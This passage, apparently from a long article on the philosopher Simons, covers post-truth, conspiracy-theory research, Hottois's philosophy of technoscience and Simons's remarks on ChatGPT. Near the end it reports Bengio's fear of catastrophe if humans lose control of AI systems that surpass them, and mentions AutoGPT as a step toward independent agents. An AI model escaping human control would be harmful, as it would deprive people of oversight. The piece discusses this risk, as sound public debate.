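A popular explanation blames postmodernism and thinkers such as Jacques Derrida and Michel Foucault, whom critics accuse of treating all truth as relative. Simons names Daniel Dennett, Lee McIntyre, Mark Elchardus and Boudry among those who make this connection. The strong version of the claim is that postmodernists directly influenced the people who spread falsehoods, as McIntyre says of the alt-right activist Mike Cernovich. The weaker and more common version is that postmodernists made relativism respectable and so weakened the defence of science.

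Against the strong claim, Simons argues that critics cannot both call postmodern writing nonsense and hold that it taught politicians to spread nonsense, unless those politicians were already doing so. This inference is hasty, since even a bad argument can give someone a new excuse. Against the weaker claim, he argues that facts have never been able to settle political disputes and that postmodernists at most warned people about this. If sceptics about science quoted Sandra Harding's feminist complaint that researchers too often test only men, it would be strange to blame feminists for undermining science.

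The comparison shows that a critic of science need not be at fault. Simons also shows that any effect of the criticism is unproven, but he does not rule one out. Harry Collins, himself a sociologist of science, thinks that his field did encourage scepticism about experts.

Climate deniers' own statements are better evidence, and they support Simons's view. Beck (2022), in *Het niemandsland van de science wars*, describes the Lavoisier Group, an Australian organisation that is named after a famous chemist and presents its members as people who simply look at the facts. Such groups cast doubt on matters where scientists agree by using real uncertainties among scientists, not by arguing that knowledge is relative.

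Simons and Beck also defend Latour, whom Boudry has called a repentant postmodernist. In a well-known 2004 article, Latour wondered whether his studies of how scientists construct facts resembled the arguments of climate sceptics. McIntyre reads this as a confession. Simons points to a later passage in which Latour denies that he is changing direction, and notes that Latour did not think being constructed made a fact false. Beck adds that Latour had already called postmodernism the most sterile and boring intellectual movement ever in 1990.

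Simons had written about Latour's view of science in a 2019 article, "Bruno Latour and the Secularization of Science". According to its abstract on PhilArchive, several sociologists have compared developments in the study of science with secularisation. On this comparison, science loses its status as something that transcends society, as God did, but it need not become less reliable. When hackers published climate scientists' emails in 2009, Latour noticed that both sides assumed a result could not be true if scientists had to put it together piece by piece. He thought the question was how well they had done so.

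### Gatekeepers old and new

Simons himself sees the quarrel over post-truth as a struggle over which institutions get to act as gatekeepers, controlling access to knowledge. Nobody can check everything personally, so people depend on journalists and scientists, who pass on some things and leave out others.

Early internet enthusiasts, and later Serres, expected that people would no longer need gatekeepers, while pessimists expected chaos. Simons thinks both groups noticed only that the old gatekeepers were disappearing. Meanwhile, companies such as Facebook, Google and Amazon were beginning to decide which news, search results and books people would see.

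These companies have different motives from the old gatekeepers. Shoshana Zuboff argues that they make money by predicting users' behaviour and selling the predictions to advertisers, so they do not care what people click on as long as they keep clicking, an attitude she calls "radical indifference". Simons remarks that even a fascist or socialist propagandist cares about the message. He says that Cambridge Analytica, which sold such predictions for political use, played a crucial role in the Brexit vote and in Trump's election. He does not show how many votes it changed, but his argument requires only that political campaigns were willing to buy its predictions.

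Simons argues that people are turning against gatekeepers, not against science. He cites research suggesting that trust in science has held up while trust in scientific institutions may have fallen, and gives the example of do-it-yourself biologists, who also object to the institutions.

Simons does see dangers for facts. The sociologist Noortje Marres uses the Volkswagen case to show how a company can support a lie with misleading data that most of the public cannot check, which makes facts less public. Hannah Arendt distinguished scientific truths, which need argument and proof, from plain facts that anyone present can witness. Trump denied a plain fact when he claimed that the sun had come out during a speech although it was raining, and people need to share such facts before they can argue about politics. Arendt was already worried about this in the 1960s. The newer difficulty is that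 newspapers and universities no longer seem to have the authority to correct such claims.

Simons suggests that anyone who wants to understand post-truth should perhaps put Frankfurt aside and read *Merchants of Doubt* by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. They show how the tobacco industry learned to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, and how others, sometimes the same people, used its methods against the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change. Simons expects that new gatekeepers will eventually establish themselves, as others did after the arrival of print, radio and television, but he worries about whose interests they will serve.

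This also changed how he saw conspiracy theories. In 2017 he had explained why a person might want one, and in 2020 he suggested treating them as tools of political propaganda. Both accounts can be true, since the people who spread a theory need not share the hopes of those who believe it.

In "Gatekeepers and Gated Communities" (2022), Simons discusses Latour's hypothesis in *Down to Earth* (2018) that climate denial, deregulation and growing inequality are connected, because elites act as if they live in another world and are leaving everyone else behind. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Simons admits that this sounds like a conspiracy theory but argues that one can make sense of it. One way to do so is to suppose that rich people who each protect themselves could produce this result without planning it together. This explanation would still need evidence that their behaviour connects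 the three trends, which might merely have occurred at the same time.

### The politics of the research

In *Een genealogie van het wetenschappelijk onderzoek naar complottheorieën*, Simons (2022) examines the people who study conspiracy theories rather than conspiracy theorists themselves. A "genealogy", in Foucault's sense, traces the conflicts through which something became a problem worth studying. Simons finds little evidence that conspiracy theories are on the rise, although many researchers begin by saying so. Joseph Uscinski and Joseph Parent analysed letters to *The New York Times* and found that the share containing conspiracy theories stayed roughly constant. Simons had already raised similar doubts in *Everyone a conspiracy theorist?*, a Durf Denken piece in Ghent University's magazine.

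Psychologists study the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. Rob Brotherton, for example, thinks everyone is prone to conspiracy thinking, partly because people expect great events to have great causes. This would explain why there are many theories about the murder of John F. Kennedy and hardly any about the failed attempt on Ronald Reagan's life.

Philosophers disagree about whether one may dismiss conspiracy theories as a class. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, lists Quassim Cassam, Keith Harris and M. Giulia Napolitano among those who find them epistemically problematic. Charles Pigden, Lee Basham and Dentith want to judge each theory on its own evidence instead.

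Some sociologists and historians ask when conspiracy theories became a problem. According to Gordon Wood, enlightened thinkers in the eighteenth century found it normal and rational to explain complex events by conspiracies. The term "conspiracy theory" appeared at the end of the nineteenth century, when newspapers listed it alongside the "murder theory" or the "suicide theory" as one possible explanation. The plural became common only in the 1960s.

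Simons argues that a political concern motivates each approach. Popper and Richard Hofstadter wanted to protect liberal democracy from extremism, and psychologists adopted this aim. David Coady and Basham distrust the state. Basham says that if a conspiracy theory about Iraq's non-existent weapons of mass destruction had been widely accepted, it could have saved lives by preventing the invasion.

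Sociologists have their own standing to defend, because they, like conspiracy theorists, explain what people do by forces those people do not see. Latour once asked what separates a conspiracy theorist from a superficial reader of the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Luc Boltanski traces both sociology and conspiracy theories to the nineteenth century, when nation states began to describe society as an order with its own laws. Once such an official description existed, others could claim that something was hidden behind it.

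Simons thinks that anyone who studies a social problem, himself included, starts from some idea of what is at stake, and he does not conclude that this makes the research unscientific. He wants the different schools to talk to each other, and he places himself closest to the sociologists. He also makes the stronger claim that researchers who adopt an approach associate themselves with its politics, even if they hold other views. This is doubtful for the philosophers, whose programme he describes as inspired by libertarianism, mainly on the basis of Coady and Basham. Someone who trusts the state can also want to judge each theory on its evidence. A political motive also does not determine who is right about Iraq.

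Simons, who had published an essay on policy based on expertise in 2021, also concludes that governments cannot simply consult the science on conspiracy theories, since each school has already chosen what the problem is. Governments first have to consider what they think is at stake for society.

### What "mainstream" could mean

*Wat betekent het dat complottheorieën mainstream worden* (Simons, 2024) distinguishes three possible meanings of the claim that conspiracy thinking has become mainstream. Cases from Simons's earlier articles help illustrate them.

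At the individual level, it means that most people believe in conspiracy theories. In one survey, only 20% of Americans agreed that climate scientists had invented climate change to make money. Yet Uscinski and Parent concluded from the available surveys that everybody believes at least one conspiracy theory. Whether most people are believers depends on whether one counts belief in a particular theory or in any theory.

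At the institutional level, it means that politicians, scientists or journalists can acceptably voice such theories in their work. Trump did so, for example, when he suggested that climate change was a Chinese hoax. A politician may get away with this even if most voters disagree.

Conspiracy theories are culturally mainstream when people can talk in terms of them without attracting strange looks or having to justify themselves. In *The Beauty Myth* (1990), Naomi Wolf described deliberate market manipulation around diets and cosmetics, and immediately added that this was not a conspiracy theory. Writers would not need such a disclaimer if conspiracy theories were culturally mainstream.

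Conspiracy thinking can therefore become more accepted in one sense and not in another. The letters to *The New York Times* show what readers wrote, but provide little evidence of what politicians can now get away with. Simons's doubts about a general increase are thus compatible with his account of the gatekeepers, which suggests looking for change in the institutions first.

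## Maastricht since 2022, and public comment on AI

After Ghent, Simons became assistant professor of philosophy of technology at Maastricht University. According to his staff page, he teaches mainly in the bachelor's programme Digital Society and in the Maastricht Science Program. He belongs to MUSTS, the university's research group for science, technology and society studies, and helped found the Society for the History of Philosophy of Technology. In Belgium, he is also a guest researcher at X-lab in Hasselt, according to his Hasselt University profile, and a voluntary staff member at the institute in Leuven where he took his doctorate, according to PhilPeople.

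Much of his work is still on French thought. In a 2023 article, he interprets Bachelard and the older philosopher Léon Brunschvicg as proposing what kind of person a scientist should be, according to its abstract on PhilArchive. In a chapter from the same year, he discusses Serres alongside Monod and Henri Atlan, who began to think about biology in terms of information theory.

Simons has more recently taken an interest in the history of Dutch philosophy of technology. In November, Simons (2025) announced on Bluesky that he was speaking in Cologne about how Dutch philosophers of technology and science had received the German thinker Helmuth Plessner. His April 2025 article on Gilbert Hottois connects the French and Dutch sides of his work.

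### A question nobody can answer

*What Will Happen to Humanity in a Million Years?* (Simons 2025) introduces the philosophy of Hottois (1946–2019), who studied and taught in Brussels and popularised the word "technoscience". No overview of his philosophy had existed in English. The paper begins with his question, "What will become of man in a million or ten million years?" Transhumanists, who want to enhance human beings through technology, and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, look for an answer. Hottois thought the question made sense but nobody could answer it, which was what interested him.

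On Simons's reading, it makes sense to ask what people will become once technology lets them rebuild their surroundings and perhaps themselves. But the same technology prevents an answer, because it keeps opening possibilities that nobody foresaw.

Hottois came to this subject through language. In his dissertation he argued that twentieth-century philosophers had become preoccupied with language in two ways. Analytic philosophers such as Rudolf Carnap and J. L. Austin studied what scientists say about nature and left nature itself to the scientists. Many continental philosophers, from Martin Heidegger to Derrida, treated the world as if it were a text to interpret.

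He attributed both habits to the rise of science. Scientists had taken over the authority to describe the world, so analytic philosophers retreated to discussing those descriptions. Continental philosophers sensed a deeper threat, because philosophers had always defined human beings by their ability to speak, and science now seemed to act on the world and on people without much need for speech. They noticed the technical side of science, but only as something to rescue philosophy from.

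Hottois used the word "technoscience" to name what both groups had missed. He meant research that requires technical manipulation, construction and invention, even in its most theoretical parts. *Hottoisian Accompaniment of Technoscience* traces his first use of the word to a 1978 article on ethics.

Simons draws eight characteristics of technoscience from Hottois's books, although Hottois never listed them. Technoscientists aim to operate on the world more than to represent it. Theory and technique are inseparable in their work, but technique comes first, because a theory serves as a plan for the next intervention. They don't say what things ultimately are. The equivalence of matter and energy, for instance, describes certain transformations but not what matter is. They care about what an object could become, whereas older science looked for its essence, and they judge a project by whether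 it works. Their research keeps changing and also changes its surroundings, so it always raises ethical questions.

Much of this fits Venter's work on the minimal genome. A principle that Hottois added to the list, "everything is possible", fits less well. He meant that no theory limits in advance what technoscientists can explore or make, so the only limits are practical. But theory stops engineers from trying to build perpetual-motion machines. In his lecture *La technoscience*, Hottois himself credits the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon with recognising that physical constraints make many technical arrangements unworkable. The principle works better as a description of how technoscientists approach their objects than as a claim about the objects.

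Simons finds the same ambiguity about technoscience in Hottois that he had found in Latour. When Hottois treats technoscience as new, he dates it from Francis Bacon.

### Symbols, techniques and time

Simons traces this ambiguity to an opposition between symbols and techniques. Symbols include language, images and ideas, which people can understand and tend to stay fixed. Techniques are physical processes that people can start without being able to describe them fully. Hottois thought that neither could be reduced to the other. Someone who believes in magic gives words a technical power they lack, and a crude neuropsychologist makes the opposite mistake by reducing the mind to the brain.

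In technoscience, people change their surroundings by technical means, interpret what they have made, and then develop it further in a direction the interpretation suggests. Hottois therefore only partly agreed with the French philosopher Michel Henry, who denounced technoscience as a kind of barbarism. Hottois thought the charge applied to people who treat human culture as one more thing to manipulate, not to technoscience as such.

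Simons's main claim is that all this amounts to a philosophy of time. Besides the time people experience and the time of human history, Hottois took seriously a cosmic time that began long before humans and will go on for billions of years, with or without them. Scientists had no written sources for prehistory, so they reconstructed it from physical evidence and found a long series of accidents that followed no plan. By analogy, Hottois spoke of a "posthistory", a distant future in which the stories people tell about themselves no longer make sense. He thought that people already could not anticipate what would happen more than a few decades ahead.

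His lecture helps to explain why he expected so little continuity. Simondon had blamed the fear of technology on an outdated culture, and wanted people to learn how machines work so that culture could catch up. Hottois admired this view but thought it belonged to an earlier period. Simondon assumed that technology would remake the environment and that human beings would change only through culture. Biomedical research has since made it possible to alter the body, the brain and the genome with technology. Predictions about what humans will become can therefore no longer assume that human nature is fixed.

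Hottois developed these ideas from science fiction, futurology and policy reports rather than from case studies of laboratories. He had loved science fiction since childhood and in 1981 wrote a novel, *Species Technica*, which he published twenty years later. Simons notes that philosophers now often criticise such speculative methods, but argues that they were productive for Hottois. Simons's own work on minimal genomes follows the laboratory research closely, though he shares Hottois's taste for science fiction. In a 2021 article on Stanisław Lem, whom Hottois cites, Simons distinguished five ways authors deal with first contact between humans and aliens.

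### Guiding technoscience

If scientists act on the world, philosophers have to ask what those actions do, as well as whether theories represent the world correctly. From the 1990s Hottois worked mainly on bioethics. Hottois (2018), in *Technoscience*, describes research as the work of "a plural subject in need of a moral conscience".

Hottois thought people should "guide" technoscience between two extremes, which Simons calls total symbolic closure and total technical openness. In the first, a culture would decide in advance what human beings may become, while in the second, people would do whatever was technically possible. Hottois wanted above all to preserve diversity, including what he called "ethicity", the human capacity for ethics. He reasoned that people cannot be the standard for judging technoscience if it alters their capacity to judge.

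The Dutch philosophers Hans Achterhuis and Peter-Paul Verbeek took the idea of guidance from him. They belong to the "empirical turn" in Dutch philosophy of technology, whose members study particular technologies in use. Simons argues that they borrowed selectively, keeping the idea that technology and morality are both always changing but leaving out the idea that technology and symbols have different kinds of time. He thinks this second idea could be the basis for a new way of criticising technologies and cultural practices.

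Such criticism would have to establish more than a delay. Hottois claims that parliaments and laboratories belong to different kinds of time, and a faster parliament would not remove that difference. If a parliament needs ten years to revise a law on embryo research while laboratories change their methods every year, that shows only that parliaments are slow.

It is also unclear how anyone can guide something nobody can predict. Hottois has a partial answer, because preserving the capacity for ethics leaves later people free to make their own choices and does not require predicting them. But someone still has to judge which steps would destroy that capacity, which takes at least some foresight. A longtermist could add that we can care whether humans will exist in a million years without knowing what they will be like.

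### Essays and reviews in Dutch

Simons also writes for Dutch-speaking readers outside his own speciality. His essay *Hoe te leven met onze uitvindingen* ("How to live with our inventions", 2023) appeared in the philosophy magazine *Wijsgerig Perspectief*. He has published more often in *de Uil van Minerva*, a journal of the history and philosophy of culture. He and Hannes Van Engeland wrote the introduction to its 2021 theme issue on French historical epistemology. He wrote about the "analytic existentialism" of Arnold Burms in 2022 and later published an interview with him there.

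PhilArchive also lists his 2022 review of Lode Lauwaert's book on technology and AI, *Wij, robots* ("We, robots"), and a 2023 review of Arjen Kleinherenbrink's book on Latour. Two other pieces from 2023 are titled "De grote weigering" ("The great refusal") and "Fuck de media, red de pers" ("Fuck the media, save the press").

In February 2024 he joined a public panel on the ethics of AI at the Lumière cinema in Maastricht, after a screening of the film *Hi, AI*. According to a fellow panellist's *Talks and presentations*, the mathematician Ann Dooms also took part, and Katleen Gabriels organised the evening for the Maastricht Young Academy.

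### ChatGPT when it was new

Simons's fullest public remarks on AI come from a 2023 group interview with his colleagues Flora Lysen and Maximilian Roßmann, Maastricht University's *Why ChatGPT has generated so much hype*. He was much calmer about machine writing than Heidegger, who, by Hottois's account, saw the technical takeover of language as the greatest danger of all.

"Tell me what you think about AI and I tell you who you are," Simons said. At a debate among students and staff, he had noticed how much people assumed about students. Many universities felt they had to act firmly against fraud, but his impression was that the students were curious and did not intend to cheat themselves out of an education they had chosen. A public debate may not attract the students who do intend to cheat, but his point was that universities had judged students before knowing what they intended.

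Simons called ChatGPT a good tool as long as people do not expect facts or knowledge from it, because it only generates text. He added that most everyday talk does not serve to pass on information either. In his view, the hard part of writing is often leaving out what is irrelevant, and someone who can tell the chatbot precisely enough what to write has usually written that kind of text before. This is true of much academic writing. But people can often recognise a good text they could not have written, as editors do, and a user can keep asking for changes until the result is right.

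Simons attributed the awe that ChatGPT inspired to people's assumption that a human being has written whatever they read. He thought this expectation might change, especially for commercial texts, and that it already hardly matters who or what produced some texts, such as signs, instructions and lists of ingredients. That seems right about authorship, though not about responsibility. A reader with a nut allergy needs someone to have checked the list of ingredients, whoever or whatever wrote it.

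Simons also wondered whether the hype would die down fairly quickly. He had used ChatGPT for a couple of days, enjoyed it and then got bored. Roßmann, who had used it to turn his own papers into punk-rock songs, was more convinced that it was useful. Roßmann's view has held up better, since by 2026 chatbots had become ordinary tools for work and study, and AI systems were doing much more than generating text for a person to read.

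### Who talks about existential risk?

Roßmann hoped that the debate would lead people to act on labour conditions, inequality and AI's energy use. Simons replied that people have this hope with every new technology, and he was not confident that ChatGPT would draw attention to the most relevant issues. He pointed out that AI companies often also fund think tanks, which then amplify the companies' public-relations statements, for example about existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity.

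The remark recalls his work on post-truth, but the tobacco industry played down the dangers of its product, so a separate explanation is needed for why AI companies would play theirs up. They may do so because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful, or because talk of a distant catastrophe distracts from the problems Roßmann listed.

Yet some of the best-known warnings came from scientists outside these companies. In *Ik heb de gevaren van AI niet ernstig genoeg genomen* ("I did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough"), Deckmyn (2023) interviewed Yoshua Bengio for the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard*. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, helped invent the methods behind modern AI. He expected machines to surpass human beings within 5 to 20 years, whereas a year earlier he would have said 20 to 100. He feared catastrophe if people lost control of such machines or misused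 them, and he wanted a regulator that could update its rules quickly.

Bengio had changed his mind because the systems could mostly answer questions unlike those in their training data, which he had not expected. He also doubted that a machine is harmless just because it only produces text. If it can answer questions, someone can ask it which action would best serve a goal and then carry out that action. Programmers had already built AutoGPT, which turned ChatGPT into a more or less independent assistant. Bengio thought AutoGPT was too weak to be dangerous, but that a somewhat better model might be.

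Both men can be right, because a company can promote a warning that a scientist gives sincerely. Bengio found it not very coherent for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to call for regulation and then say his company could not possibly comply with the European rules. But the funding of think tanks is not evidence of how large the risk is. Simons himself had made a similar point about research on conspiracy theories.

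Loute (2026) argues that ethicists should study the promises made about new technologies, because people use them to attract resources and influence policy and investment. Loute counts Hottois's reading of transhumanism among the approaches that leave such promises outside ethics. This objection is awkward for anyone who wants to revive Hottois's speculative method, because companies also tell stories about the far future, and a philosopher who borrows one to think about technology has some reason to ask where it came from.
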